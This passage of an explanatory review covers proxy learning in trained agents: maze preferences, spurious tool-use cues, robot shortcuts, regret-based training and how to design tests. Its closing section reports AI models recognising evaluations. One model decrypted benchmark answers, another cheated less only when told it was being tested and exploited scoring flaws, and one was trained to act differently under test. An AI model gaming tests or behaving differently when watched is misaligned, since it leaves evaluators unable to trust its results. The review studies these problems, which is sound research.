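A 400-point lead therefore means odds of ten to one. Scores fitted to three-quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the preferred object in 89.73% of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties. This would be impossible if the agents chose at random or had circular preferences, such as preferring crosses to rings, rings to diamonds and diamonds to crosses. The training reward did not require consistent preferences among unfamiliar objects, but the agents mostly had them.

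Shape generally influenced the agents' choices more than colour did. Crosses had the strongest influence, and black, which was also the colour of the walls, had the weakest. But the result depended on the particular shape. An agent trained on red crosses strongly preferred crosses to red things, whereas one trained on red diamonds strongly preferred red things and had only a weak preference for diamonds.

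This helps explain an apparent conflict with the earlier maze agent, which chose a yellow gem over a red line that it often had trouble seeing. In both experiments, the agents may have followed whichever feature their network could detect most easily. Brown and Young attribute their agents' general tendency to follow shape to their convolutional networks, an image-processing design that earlier studies had also found to favour shape.

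### Earlier goals persist

Agents trained on one goal and then another kept some preferences from the first. One agent, trained on blue diamonds and then on crosses, went for crosses but also kept a strong preference for blue things and for diamonds, although neither feature had earned it any reward in the second stage.

When the two goals shared a feature, the second stage strengthened the agent's preference for that feature and made it harder for the agent to learn the new feature. An agent trained first to seek red diamonds and then red crosses became more attracted to red, but it valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on red crosses. Heading for red objects already earned the reward, so learning the shape would have added little. Reversing the order of two such goals could change the final preferences considerably.

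Psychologists have found a similar effect in animals, called blocking. An animal that already expects food when it hears a tone learns little about a light that comes on at the same time. This means that training an agent further on the intended goal may do little to remove a proxy if following the proxy still earns the reward, so the new training has to include cases where the proxy fails.

### Predicting preferences from training

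Brown and Young also tried to predict an agent's choices from its training history alone. Their method, latent policy gradients, replaces the network with a very small model and simulates how training would change it:

1. Describe each object by ten features, four colours and six shapes. The list $\phi$ has a 1 for the object's colour, a 1 for its shape and 0 everywhere else.
2. Describe the agent by ten hidden numbers, $w$, and calculate the value of an object as $v = \phi \cdot Sw$. The matrix $S$ is the same for every agent. It lets some features count more than others, and lets training on one feature affect the value of another.
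3. Convert values into predicted choices. If the agent can reach object $a$, object $b$ or neither, the probability of reaching $a$ is $e^{v_a}/(e^{v_a} + e^{v_b} + 1)$.
4. Simulate training by changing $w$ in 100 small steps that increase $p + \tau h(p)$. Here $p$ is the probability of reaching the training goal, and $h(p)$ measures how uncertain the outcome is. The second term keeps the simulated agent from becoming perfectly reliable.
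5. If there is a second goal, repeat the simulation for that goal, starting from the $w$ that the first stage produced.
6. Compare the predictions with the real agents' choices, and adjust $S$, $\tau$ and the starting value of $w$ to improve the match.

The model has 57 adjustable numbers for all 298 agents together, while each real network has 4.8 million weights.

With only the goal in the maze, the simulated training settles when the goal's value reaches $1/\tau$. The fitted $\tau$ is 0.698, which gives a value of 1.43 and an 81% chance of reaching the goal. If every value starts at zero, training on goal $g$ gives another object $o$ the value

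$$v_o = \frac{1}{\tau} \cdot \frac{\phi_o \cdot SS^{\top}\phi_g}{\phi_g \cdot SS^{\top}\phi_g}.$$

The fraction measures how similarly the network treats the two objects. With the fitted numbers, training on a red cross gives a blue cross 63% of the goal's value and a red ring only 25%. Training on a red diamond gives a blue diamond 42% and a red ring 47%. The formula therefore predicts a strong preference for shape after training on the cross and a slight preference for colour after training on the diamond, in line with the real agents' behaviour.

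The table compares the full model with simpler versions. The loss measures how far the predicted probabilities were from the real ones, so 0 is a perfect match. The last column shows the share of pairs, excluding near-ties, in which the model correctly predicted the agent's favourite.

| Version | Loss | Favourite predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.151 | 87.7% |
| Ignores the order of the stages | 0.153 | 87.1% |
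| No effect of one feature on another | 0.177 | 84.2% |
| Uses only the last stage | 0.204 | 77.3% |
| Equal chances for every outcome | 0.368 | – |

No model that adds separate values for colour and shape could have a loss below 0.125, even if fitted directly to each agent's choices, so the full model closes about 89% of the gap between guessing and the best such a model could do. Its loss was almost the same, 0.153, for agents left out of the fitting. But when Brown and Young considered only the episodes in which the agent reached one of the objects, the model predicted the favourite in 79% of pairs, so some of its success comes from predicting when an agent will reach neither.

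Information about the first stage clearly helped, since the version that used only the last stage did much worse. Information about the order of the stages added little, even though order had a large effect on some agents. The model may not yet represent that effect well.

All the agents used the same type of network and the same algorithm, PPO, and the researchers trained only one agent for each training history. Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that agents trained the same way can differ in their preferences because of the random seed alone. Repeating some training histories would show how much of the remaining error is due to chance.

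### A false cue for using a tool

Language models trained by reinforcement learning can also learn to rely on false cues. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 500 factual questions, where web search is useful, and 500 maths problems, where running Python code is useful. The model earned a reward when its final answer was correct. During training, every factual question included an irrelevant cue, such as a label that looked like a web-index entry, and the maths problems had no cue.

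After training, the researchers gave the model the same maths problems with and without the cue. On GSM8K, a set of school-level problems, the model searched the web for 40.1% of problems with the web-index label and 0.9% of those without it, a difference of 39.2 percentage points. On harder problems, the difference was 19.9 points. The other two cues also had substantial effects. An instruction about how to format the answer increased searches slightly more than the label did on the harder problems, but much less on GSM8K.

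The model's accuracy on GSM8K was 83.0% with the label and 84.4% without it, so an evaluation that checked only the answers would have given little sign of the needless searches. The model could search, ignore the results and still solve the problem.

Yang and colleagues also tried the reverse, adding Python-like cues to the maths problems during training. The cues had little effect on how often the model ran code for factual questions. The researchers suggest that an agent links a cue to a tool only after it has learned to use the tool well. Over 30 training steps, accuracy rose from about 45% to 75% on the factual questions but stayed between 45% and 50% on the maths problems.

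The cue's meaning also mattered. When the researchers attached the Python-like cues to factual questions instead, the cues increased needless searches by at most 3.5 points. Cues that suggested searching had no clear effect on code use when attached to maths problems.

A simpler explanation may also account for the role of competence. Searching helped the model earn rewards on factual questions, so training reinforced searching along with whatever prompted it. Running code may have earned too little extra reward for training to reinforce it in the same way. Training on maths problems that the model could solve only by running code would help test this.

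In a further experiment, Yang and colleagues varied how reliably the answer-format cue went with factual questions. The table shows, in percentage points, how much the cue increased searches on maths problems.

| Cued training examples that were factual questions | Harder problems | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | +21.7 | +9.5 |
| 90% | +12.1 | +9.0 |
| 80% | +11.7 | +8.4 |
| 70% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 60% | +1.4 | 0.0 |
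| 50% | +2.1 | +0.7 |

The effect largely vanished below a correlation of 80%. Each row comes from one training run, so the exact threshold is uncertain. At 50% the cue carried no information about the type of question, so differences of about 2 points are probably noise.

Exceptions had to be more common here than in the mazes, where 10% was enough. This may be because a mouse that follows the proxy to an empty corner loses the whole reward, while a model that searches unnecessarily may lose none.

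The researchers' remedy was to make needless searches costly. Another language model judged whether each use of a tool was necessary, and the reward became

$$r = r_{\text{answer}} - 0.5\,n,$$

where $r_{\text{answer}}$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and $n$ is the number of unnecessary tool calls. Training with this reward cut the effect of all three search cues to 0.3 points or less. Accuracy on maths problems with a cue was higher than without the penalty in all six comparisons. The remedy depends on the judge, though. If it wrongly considers useful searches unnecessary, the agent will learn to avoid them, so it is important to check that the agent still searches when it needs to.

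### Training where the agent does worst

Random variety spends most of training on levels that the agent can already solve. Abdel Sadek and colleagues instead looked for levels where the agent had high regret, which is the gap between the best possible return and its own:

$$G(\pi; m) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi'; m) - V(\pi; m).$$

In minimax regret training, an adversary chooses the levels where the agent's regret is highest, and the agent learns to make that regret small. A mouse that goes straight to the corner has zero regret when the cheese is there but high regret when the cheese is somewhere else, so the adversary would choose levels of the second kind.

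In theory, minimizing worst-case regret prevents an agent from relying on a proxy, however rarely the proxy fails. A policy that sees the whole level can in principle be optimal in every level, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero. If training gets within $\varepsilon$ of that, the policy's regret is at most $\varepsilon$ in every level, including those where the proxy fails. Ordinary training guarantees only a small average regret, which is possible even if the policy fails completely in rare levels.

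Real adversaries search less thoroughly. PLR keeps a collection of levels with high estimated regret and trains the agent on them repeatedly. ACCEL also makes small edits to these levels. To estimate regret, both methods need an estimate of the best possible return in a level. The researchers tried using the highest return the agent had ever achieved in that level, and also tried using the exact value, calculated by a separate program.

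In the corner maze, every version avoided the proxy when 1% of the levels were exceptions, whereas ordinary training needed about 10%. ACCEL with exact answers was robust in all three games, even when only one level in 100,000 was an exception.

With estimated returns, however, ACCEL did worse than ordinary training in the keys-and-chests game. The test levels had 10 keys and only 3 chests, so an agent rarely achieved a high return there by chance. If the agent has never done well in a level, its best score so far is low, and so is the estimated room for improvement. The adversary then avoids the levels the agent most needs to train on.

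The adversary also needs a way to create or find levels where the proxy and the intended goal differ. When the training levels included none, ACCEL could prevent the agent from learning the proxy only if its edits could produce such levels. Designers don't have to know the proxy beforehand, but they need a level generator that can break the correlation and a reward that is still correct when it does.

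### When the changed levels have no reward

Designers may be able to create changed levels without having a reward for them. Armstrong and colleagues tested an algorithm for this situation in CoinRun. Their agent first trained on levels with the coin at the end. It then explored 50 levels with moved coins, without reward, and recorded images from the first 50 steps of each. The algorithm compared these images with the training data and produced two possible reward functions, which corresponded to reaching the right-hand end and getting the coin.

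The designers can then train the agent to pursue both possibilities equally, or show a person an example of each and ask which is right. The table shows how often each agent got the coin across 50,000 levels.

| Agent | Got the coin |
|---|---|
| Script that moves right | 55.50% |
| Ordinary trained agent | 59.13% |
| Pursues both possible goals | 65.42% |
| Trained on the goal a person chose | 71.70% |

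A single human choice therefore made a considerable difference. But the last agent also had extra practice in levels with moved coins, which may account for some of its improvement. Training another agent for the same time on the "reach the end" reward would show how much. The algorithm is also proprietary, so it is hard for others to learn why it proposed the right two goals or whether it would in a game with less obvious alternatives.

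Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, used a language model in place of a person. They trained a maze agent for two-thirds of its 75 million steps, then showed GPT-4 examples of the agent's routes and asked how the agent might fail elsewhere. In 80% of queries, GPT-4 answered that the agent might have confused the cheese with the cheese's location.

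The researchers ran the agent in mazes where the cheese could be anywhere and had GPT-4 compare 1,800 pairs of routes. GPT-4 tended to prefer whichever route came second, so they asked it about each pair in both orders and averaged the answers. They trained a reward model to predict these preferences, then used its output as the agent's reward for the rest of its training in the original mazes.

This improved the agent's performance in the test mazes when the training region for the cheese had size 2 to 7 or size 9, with the largest gain at size 4. It made no difference at size 1, where the cheese was always in the corner. A better reward can't help there, because going to the corner and going to the cheese are the same thing in every training maze. With larger regions, the ordinary agent was already learning to look for cheese, so there was less room for improvement.

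GPT-4 solved only 10% of the mazes itself, but when it was given a route, it was correct 77% of the time about whether the route reached the cheese. Guessing would be correct 50% of the time. A supervisor can therefore be useful without being able to do the task. But the designers had told GPT-4 that the goal was the cheese, so it didn't have to work out what they wanted.

The gains from these methods aren't directly comparable, because the CoinRun percentages include coins that agents touched by accident, while the language-model study measured average reward in mazes. To use minimax regret, designers need a correct reward in the changed levels. For the other two methods, they need changed levels and a person or system that can recognise the intended goal.

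### Robots that follow the background

Robot policies can learn visual shortcuts without any reward. In *When Listening Becomes Easier*, Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026) studied policies that receive camera images and a written instruction and produce movements. All of them learned by imitating demonstrations of the tasks, so they are evidence about shortcuts in general, not about reinforcement learning in particular.

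In each experiment, a robot learned two tasks, each paired with a different visual cue. In one simulator, it placed a cube on the left when the background was brown and on the right when it was white. The instruction always named the correct side, but the robot could also infer the side from the background. The researchers then swapped the backgrounds and recorded whether the robot completed the instructed task, attempted the task previously paired with that background, or did neither. This distinguishes a robot that competently follows the wrong cue from one that has lost its skill.

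Designers could remove a cue from the input, as Delfosse and colleagues did with the opponent in Pong, but a robot needs its camera images. Gerigk and colleagues used task scrubbing instead. During training, a small additional network is trained to identify the task from the processed image, while the part of the policy that processes images is trained to make this difficult. This keeps changing the visual signal for the task, so the policy learns to rely on the instruction, which stays the same.

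The table shows results from another simulator, where the cue was the camera angle. Each cell gives the average percentage of episodes before and after scrubbing. The first two result columns cover swapped cues, and the last covers the pairings used in training.

| Policy | Did the instructed task | Followed the cue | Success in familiar pairings |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 10 → 73 | 0 → 0 | 62 → 74 |
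| MiniVLA | 0 → 26 | 100 → 0 | 50 → 44 |
| π0 | 0 → 48 | 99 → 0 | 70 → 69 |
| π0.5 | 0 → 28 | 100 → 28 | 66 → 45 |

Before scrubbing, π0 almost always followed the cue and attempted the wrong task, so it had learned a shortcut. SmolVLA failed nearly as often but never followed the cue, which suggests it had lost skill instead. Scrubbing helped with both problems but was less reliable for π0.5, where one of three training runs still followed the cue about 90% of the time.

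Two versions of SmolVLA learned to move cups with a physical robot from demonstrations in which cup colour and background both matched the task. When the researchers swapped these cues, scrubbing raised success from 47.5% to 92.5% for one version and from 0% to 100% for the other. These results come from one training run per condition and 40 test episodes with swapped cues.

The data alone doesn't determine which shortcut a policy learns. All the simulator policies in the table saw the same two tasks and camera angles, but their shortcut rates differed before scrubbing. Replacing only the part of SmolVLA that processes images and language raised its average shortcut rate from 0% to 45%. General ability didn't predict shortcut use either, since the variant built on the model with the best average benchmark results had a high shortcut rate.

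After scrubbing, the policy relied more on the instruction, but the cue remained in its internal signals. A simple classifier trained afterwards could still identify the task from them. Directly penalising attention to the image was less effective, and π0 still followed the cue in 68% of episodes with this penalty.

The strength of scrubbing has to be set separately for each policy and task. Gerigk and colleagues used one training run to choose the strength that gave the best results with swapped cues and, where possible, no loss in familiar situations. This required knowing which cue to swap and testing the policy with it swapped. They have not yet found a reliable way to choose the strength from familiar situations alone. Designers would need one to use the method against a shortcut they hadn't discovered.

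## What does passing or failing such a test prove?

Designers who have tried to train an agent not to rely on a proxy will want to test the agent again. But it may score low in the changed environment for reasons unrelated to the proxy, or score high because the designers ran too few episodes or changed the wrong part of the environment.

### Other reasons for a lower score

In Bank Heist, the player can destroy pursuing police cars with dynamite. One of the changed versions in *JAXtari*, the rebuilt set of Atari games, deducts 500 points for this. A trained agent's score may well fall, but only because the agent keeps doing what worked in training. This version changes the task itself, and Delfosse and colleagues recommend reporting such changes separately.

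A tester can check each alternative explanation with a separate control:

| Other explanation | Control | Result that counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| The picture looks unfamiliar | Change the picture but leave the cue working | The agent still plays well |
| The game is harder | Train new agents in the changed game | They score about as well as the old agents did in the original |
| A different strategy is now best | Run a script that follows the intended strategy | It does well in both versions |
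| Points are harder for anyone to get | Run random play in both versions | Its score stays the same |
| The result was luck | Train more agents with different random seeds | Most of them fail in the same way |

To control for the effect of an unfamiliar picture, the tester should change the picture about as much as the test does. If the test hides the opponent's paddle in Pong, the control could paint the paddle a new colour and let it keep following the ball. An agent that plays well with the repainted paddle but badly with the hidden one probably needed the information the paddle gave. If the agent plays badly in both cases, hiding the paddle shows little about the proxy. *JAXtari* makes this control easy to run because it includes plain rectangles that can replace the usual pictures without affecting the rules.

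Training new agents shows whether the changed game is playable, as it did for the frozen opponent. But the new agents may have found a different strategy, so their success doesn't show that the old strategy should still work. The script is useful here because it plays a fixed strategy, which in Pong would be to keep the paddle level with the ball. If the script wins in both versions, an agent that had learned to follow the ball should win in both too.

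A skilled agent may succeed by accident far more often than a random one, so random play is a weak baseline. In CoinRun, a better baseline was how often the agent reached the coin when the coin was invisible.

### A crossed design for Pong

Testers can use a crossed design to distinguish reliance on the opponent from general confusion. They make each cue, the ball and the opponent, either informative or uninformative, and run all four combinations.

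Researchers could make the opponent uninformative by having its paddle repeat its movements from an earlier rally. They could make the ball uninformative by hiding the real ball and drawing one that follows a recorded path. *JAXtari* should allow this, because it draws the picture in a separate step from the game's rules. The agent would always see two paddles and one ball, each moving in a familiar way, and only the relationships between them would change.

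The numbers below are invented examples of the percentage of balls that three imaginary agents would return. The agent's paddle covers about a tenth of its range, so an agent without information about the ball's position would return about 10%.

| Imaginary agent | Both informative | Only the ball | Only the opponent | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the ball | 95 | 95 | 10 | 10 |
| Follows the opponent | 95 | 10 | 95 | 10 |
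| Gets confused when the cues disagree | 95 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Freezing the opponent roughly tests the "only the ball" condition, in which the agent that follows the opponent and the confused agent both return 10% of balls. Their scores differ when only the opponent is informative, because the agent that follows the opponent can still play without seeing the real ball and the confused agent can't. Success in that condition is therefore strong evidence that an agent relies on the opponent as a proxy.

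Testers should report all four results. If they average over the other cue, the confused agent seems to gain

$$\frac{(95-10)+(10-10)}{2} = 42.5$$

percentage points from an informative opponent and the same from an informative ball. This makes it look as if the agent uses both cues equally, when it really fails whenever either one is wrong.

An agent that aims halfway between the ball and the opponent would also produce the confused pattern. With the ball at height 130 and the opponent at 60, it would go to 95 and miss. To detect this, the tester can record the agent's paddle height $p$ along with the displayed heights of the ball, $b$, and the opponent, $o$, and fit

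$$p = \alpha b + \beta o + c.$$

An agent that aims halfway between the two heights has $\alpha$ and $\beta$ near 0.5, and one that ignores both heights has $\alpha$ and $\beta$ near 0. In ordinary Pong, the two heights are too closely correlated for anyone to estimate $\alpha$ and $\beta$ reliably.

The testers should also train a new agent in the condition where only the opponent is informative, to check that this condition is playable. Agent B, which had trained on all four grass-and-sand mazes, served the same purpose in *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety*.

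With 100 independent balls in each condition, the standard errors would be 2 or 3 percentage points, so a gap between 10% and 95% would be far too large to be due to chance. But the result would apply only to the agent tested, and another agent trained in the same way might play differently.

### What thirty successes show

Suppose an agent passes all 30 of its test episodes. If its true failure rate is $p$ and the episodes are independent, the probability of seeing no failures is $(1-p)^{30}$. This drops to 5% when

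$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/30} \approx 0.095.$$

At 95% confidence, an agent that passes all 30 test episodes could still have a failure rate of almost 10%. Ruling out a failure rate above 1% takes 299 episodes without a failure, and ruling out one above 0.1% takes about 3,000.

The episodes may not be independent, either. In the *JAXtari* experiments, the agents always took the action that their policy rated highest, and sticky actions were off. Each episode started with a random number of idle steps, up to 30. In a game with no randomness of its own, two episodes with the same number of idle steps would be identical.

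A larger problem arises when the question is about the training method. Delfosse and colleagues ran ten episodes for each of three random seeds, which makes 30 episodes but only three trained agents. Suppose all three had passed perfectly. The share of training runs that produce a flawed agent could still be as high as

$$1 - 0.05^{1/3} \approx 0.63.$$

It would take 59 training runs, all without the flaw, to bring this limit down to 5%.

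Usually, episodes from one agent are partly informative about other agents. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the outcomes of two episodes played by the same agent, the 30 episodes are worth about

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{30}{1 + 9\rho}$$

independent ones for estimating how the training method performs on average. This is 30 if $\rho$ is 0, about 5 if it is 0.5, and 3 if each agent either always passes or always fails.

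Results can differ greatly between training runs. For example, task scrubbing failed in one of the three training runs of the robot policy π0.5, and the policy from that run still mostly followed the camera angle. *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Packer, Gao and colleagues, 2018) also cites evidence that results on simulated-robot tasks can depend heavily on the random seed.

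Interquartile means can hide failures here too, since an agent could fail in a fifth of its 30 episodes and still score well. If testers are worried that the agent sometimes does something badly wrong, they should count the failures.

### What follows from coping with every change?

More episodes give a better estimate of how an agent handles one change. Success under many different changes can also show what the agent must have learned about its environment. Richens and Everitt (2024) prove a theorem about this in *Robust agents learn causal world models*.

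The analysis covers an agent that observes part of its environment and makes one decision. Its utility depends on the decision and on variables that affect one another. A local intervention changes one of these variables by a fixed rule that doesn't depend on the others, such as putting a pill on the left or moving an object three squares. A mixture applies one of several interventions at random, with known probabilities.

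The theorem rests on these main assumptions:

- The agent knows which intervention or mixture applies.
- It chooses optimally under every mixture of local interventions.
- At least some changes to the environment change which policy is best.
- Its decision doesn't affect the variables that determine its utility.

Under these conditions, the agent's choices are almost always enough to reconstruct the causal relationships among all the variables that influence its utility. The exceptions are finely tuned cases, such as a variable that affects how much the utility varies but never its average.

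A version of the T-shaped maze shows how this can work. Suppose that the agent must choose a side before it sees the pill, and that the pill is on the left with probability $p$, which is more than one half. The tester tells the agent that, with probability $q$, someone will put the pill on the right. Otherwise, it stays where it is. The pill is then on the left with probability $(1-q)p$, so an optimal agent goes left while this is above one half. The tester raises $q$ until the agent switches sides, at $q^*$, and calculates

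$$p = \frac{1}{2(1-q^*)}.$$

If the agent switches at 0.375, $p$ is 0.8. To learn whether the floor affects where the pill goes, the tester can then repeat the procedure with the floor set to grass and with it set to sand, observing only which way the agent turns. The two values of $p$ will differ if the floor has an effect, and will be the same if the floor and the pill's location are only correlated.

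A nearly optimal agent's behavior gives the tester only an approximate estimate of $p$. If finding the pill is worth 1 and the agent's expected return is always within 0.05 of the best possible, the agent might switch a little early or late, and the estimate would fall between about 0.76 and 0.84. Richens and Everitt prove that, in general, the error grows in proportion to the regret (the shortfall in expected return) when the regret is small. This error may make weak causal links impossible to detect.

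The theorem applies only to agents that succeed under every mixture, and no finite set of tests can establish that. Passing a few tests supports a much weaker conclusion. An agent that beats the frozen Pong opponent doesn't depend on that opponent moving with the ball, but it may still depend on the ball's colour. A varied set of tests is therefore more informative than the same number of tests of one feature. Richens and Everitt expect that robustness to fewer changes would still show some causal knowledge, though less complete.

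Real agents also have to discover changes through their senses, and the blog post *summary of robust agents learn causal world model* criticises the assumption that the agent is told about them directly. Richens and Everitt argue that this assumption makes their result stronger, because coping with a known change is easier than coping with an unknown one, so any knowledge needed for the easier task is also needed for the harder one. The post also objects to the term "world model", since the theorem concerns behaviour. An outsider can reconstruct causal relationships from the agent's choices, but this doesn't mean that some part of its network stores them or uses them to plan.

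The original theorem assumes that an agent's actions don't affect its environment, which excludes most games. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) extends it to tasks where actions do affect the environment, including sequences of decisions made with incomplete information.

Failing a test doesn't prove that an agent lacks causal knowledge. A corner-seeking mouse might know where the cheese is and how to reach it. Richens and Everitt prove that someone with a complete causal model can work out the best policy for any utility that depends on the same variables, so the same model would be as useful to a mouse seeking the corner as to one seeking cheese.

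### Predicting behaviour in the next environment

Testers usually want to know what the agent will do in situations they haven't tried. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) calculate how well the agent's earlier behaviour can predict this, assuming the agent acts on an accurate model of the environment where the testers observed it.

In one example, a medical system chooses between treatments A and B. It has learned exactly how they work in ordinary patients. Doctors then start giving everyone an additional drug that fixes blood pressure at a level only 40% of patients had before. Among those patients, A had helped everyone and B had helped half. Nobody has seen how the treatments work when the drug brings the other 60% to that level, and the system's past choices don't show what it predicts.

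The system's estimate of the share of all patients A would help could be anywhere from 40% to 100%, and its estimate for B could be anywhere from 20% to 80%. So it could rate A as much as 80 percentage points better than B or as much as 40 points worse. An observer can't rule out either choice, even with unlimited data on how the system behaved before.

The range gets wider if the system may be pursuing a proxy. If the observer knows only that the proxy indicates health for at least 90% of healthy patients, the system could rate A up to 82 points better or 64 points worse. If the observer knows nothing about how the proxy relates to health, every preference is possible.

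Observing the agent in more environments can narrow these ranges, especially if the tests set some of the same variables that will change later. But if the agent learns that something has changed without learning how, its earlier behaviour doesn't rule out any decision. A good test record is therefore most useful when the new environment differs from the tested ones in known ways.

### Public tests and unknown proxies

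Once a set of changes is public, developers can train on it. Packer and colleagues varied the physical settings in six simulated control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart. Agents trained with ordinary algorithms on a range of settings did fairly well in new environments within that range, but less well outside it. An agent trained on the published changes to a game could likewise do well on those changes and similar ones but fail on other kinds.

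Delfosse and colleagues encourage developers to use *JAXtari* to vary games during training, which may well produce better agents. But if the training includes the frozen opponent, beating it no longer shows how the agent handles an unfamiliar opponent, so testers need to keep some kinds of change private.

Developers can also overfit without training on the tests, by trying many agents and keeping the best. As an invented example, suppose that each flawed agent has a 10% chance of passing a short test by luck. If a developer tries 20 of them, the probability that at least one passes is

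$$1 - 0.9^{20} \approx 0.88.$$

The developer should test the chosen agent again on fresh episodes and, ideally, on changes that played no part in the choice.

Private tests still cover only the proxies that someone thought of. *Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* points out that finding the feature responsible for a failure can be much harder than discovering the failure.

One possible response is to let a program study the agent and design changes for it. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnvHarness*, do this to train language-model agents. Their system works in four steps:

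1. It runs the agent on a task and records its successes and failures.
2. A language model looks for weaknesses in the records, such as repeating the same actions.
3. The model writes a change to the environment that targets one of them.
4. The system runs the agent again in the changed environment, then accepts, revises or rejects the change.

For example, if the task is to put a clean mug on a desk, the system can hide the mug in a drawer so that the agent has to search for it. If the agent depends on a fragile shortcut, the system can block the action that makes the shortcut possible. The original program still checks for success, so the language model doesn't have to write a new one.

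Huang and colleagues used the resulting runs to write advice for the agent. On unfamiliar household tasks in a text-based simulator, agents with this advice succeeded 70.4% of the time, compared with 61.4% for agents with advice from the original environments. On a set of software bugs, success rose from 49.9% to 52.6%, and the agents took 9.8% fewer steps. With reinforcement learning in the household simulator, success rose from 81.4% to 87.9% on familiar kinds of task but fell from 89.6% to 88.8% on unfamiliar ones.

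These results show that the adapted environments are useful for training, but Huang and colleagues didn't design them to certify agents. When an agent always succeeds, the system makes the task harder, so a later failure might have nothing to do with a proxy. Testers would still need the controls for difficulty and unfamiliarity. In the main experiments, the agent and the system that diagnosed it also used the same language model, so both may have missed some of the same problems. The adapted environments also keep the original success check, including any loopholes in it.

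When a system chooses environments to expose an agent's weaknesses, the agent's failure rate in them isn't an estimate of its failure rate in ordinary use. These environments would be most useful for suggesting a proxy that the agent might rely on, which testers could then examine with a crossed design and fresh episodes.

### When an agent recognises the test

Language models can often distinguish tests from ordinary use. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple classifier could separate test prompts from ordinary ones using the internal activity of each of six models. Given one prompt of each kind, it would rank them correctly more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports that the model sometimes recognised the web-search benchmark it was working on and decrypted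 the answers.

Recognizing a test could bias a model's results in either direction. According to *EvalDetectBench* (2026), a model might behave well because it is being tested, or badly because it detects that its actions in a simulation have no real consequences. If every changed environment looks like a test, testers never see how the model handles the changes when it does not detect a test. The grass-and-sand maze has the same kind of confounding.

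Researchers can measure how much an agent's behaviour depends on knowing it is being tested by running the same environment with and without a sign that it is a test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment that gave Claude models a task designed to tempt them to cheat. Adding a line that said the environment measured agents' behaviour cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%. The same line had little effect on the earlier Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. The experiment was quick, used one task, and announced the test much more openly than most evaluations would. Fable 5.2 also exploited flaws in the scoring of an ordinary programming task, so a low cheating rate in obvious traps may not carry over to other work.

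Models that recognise a test don't always behave differently. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models sometimes said they were being tested, but this had little effect on what they did. Testers therefore have to measure the effect separately for each model. Anthropic reported that 43% of transcripts from its behavioural audit of Claude Mythos 5.2 scored high for test awareness, meaning that awareness appeared to influence a specific choice. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) points out that this figure doesn't show whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, or by how much.

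Researchers can also try to suppress a model's recognition that it is being tested. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes an experiment in which Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test. They then adjusted the model's internal activity so that it behaved during a test as it did with real users. Outside evaluators can do this only if the developer gives them access to the model's internals.
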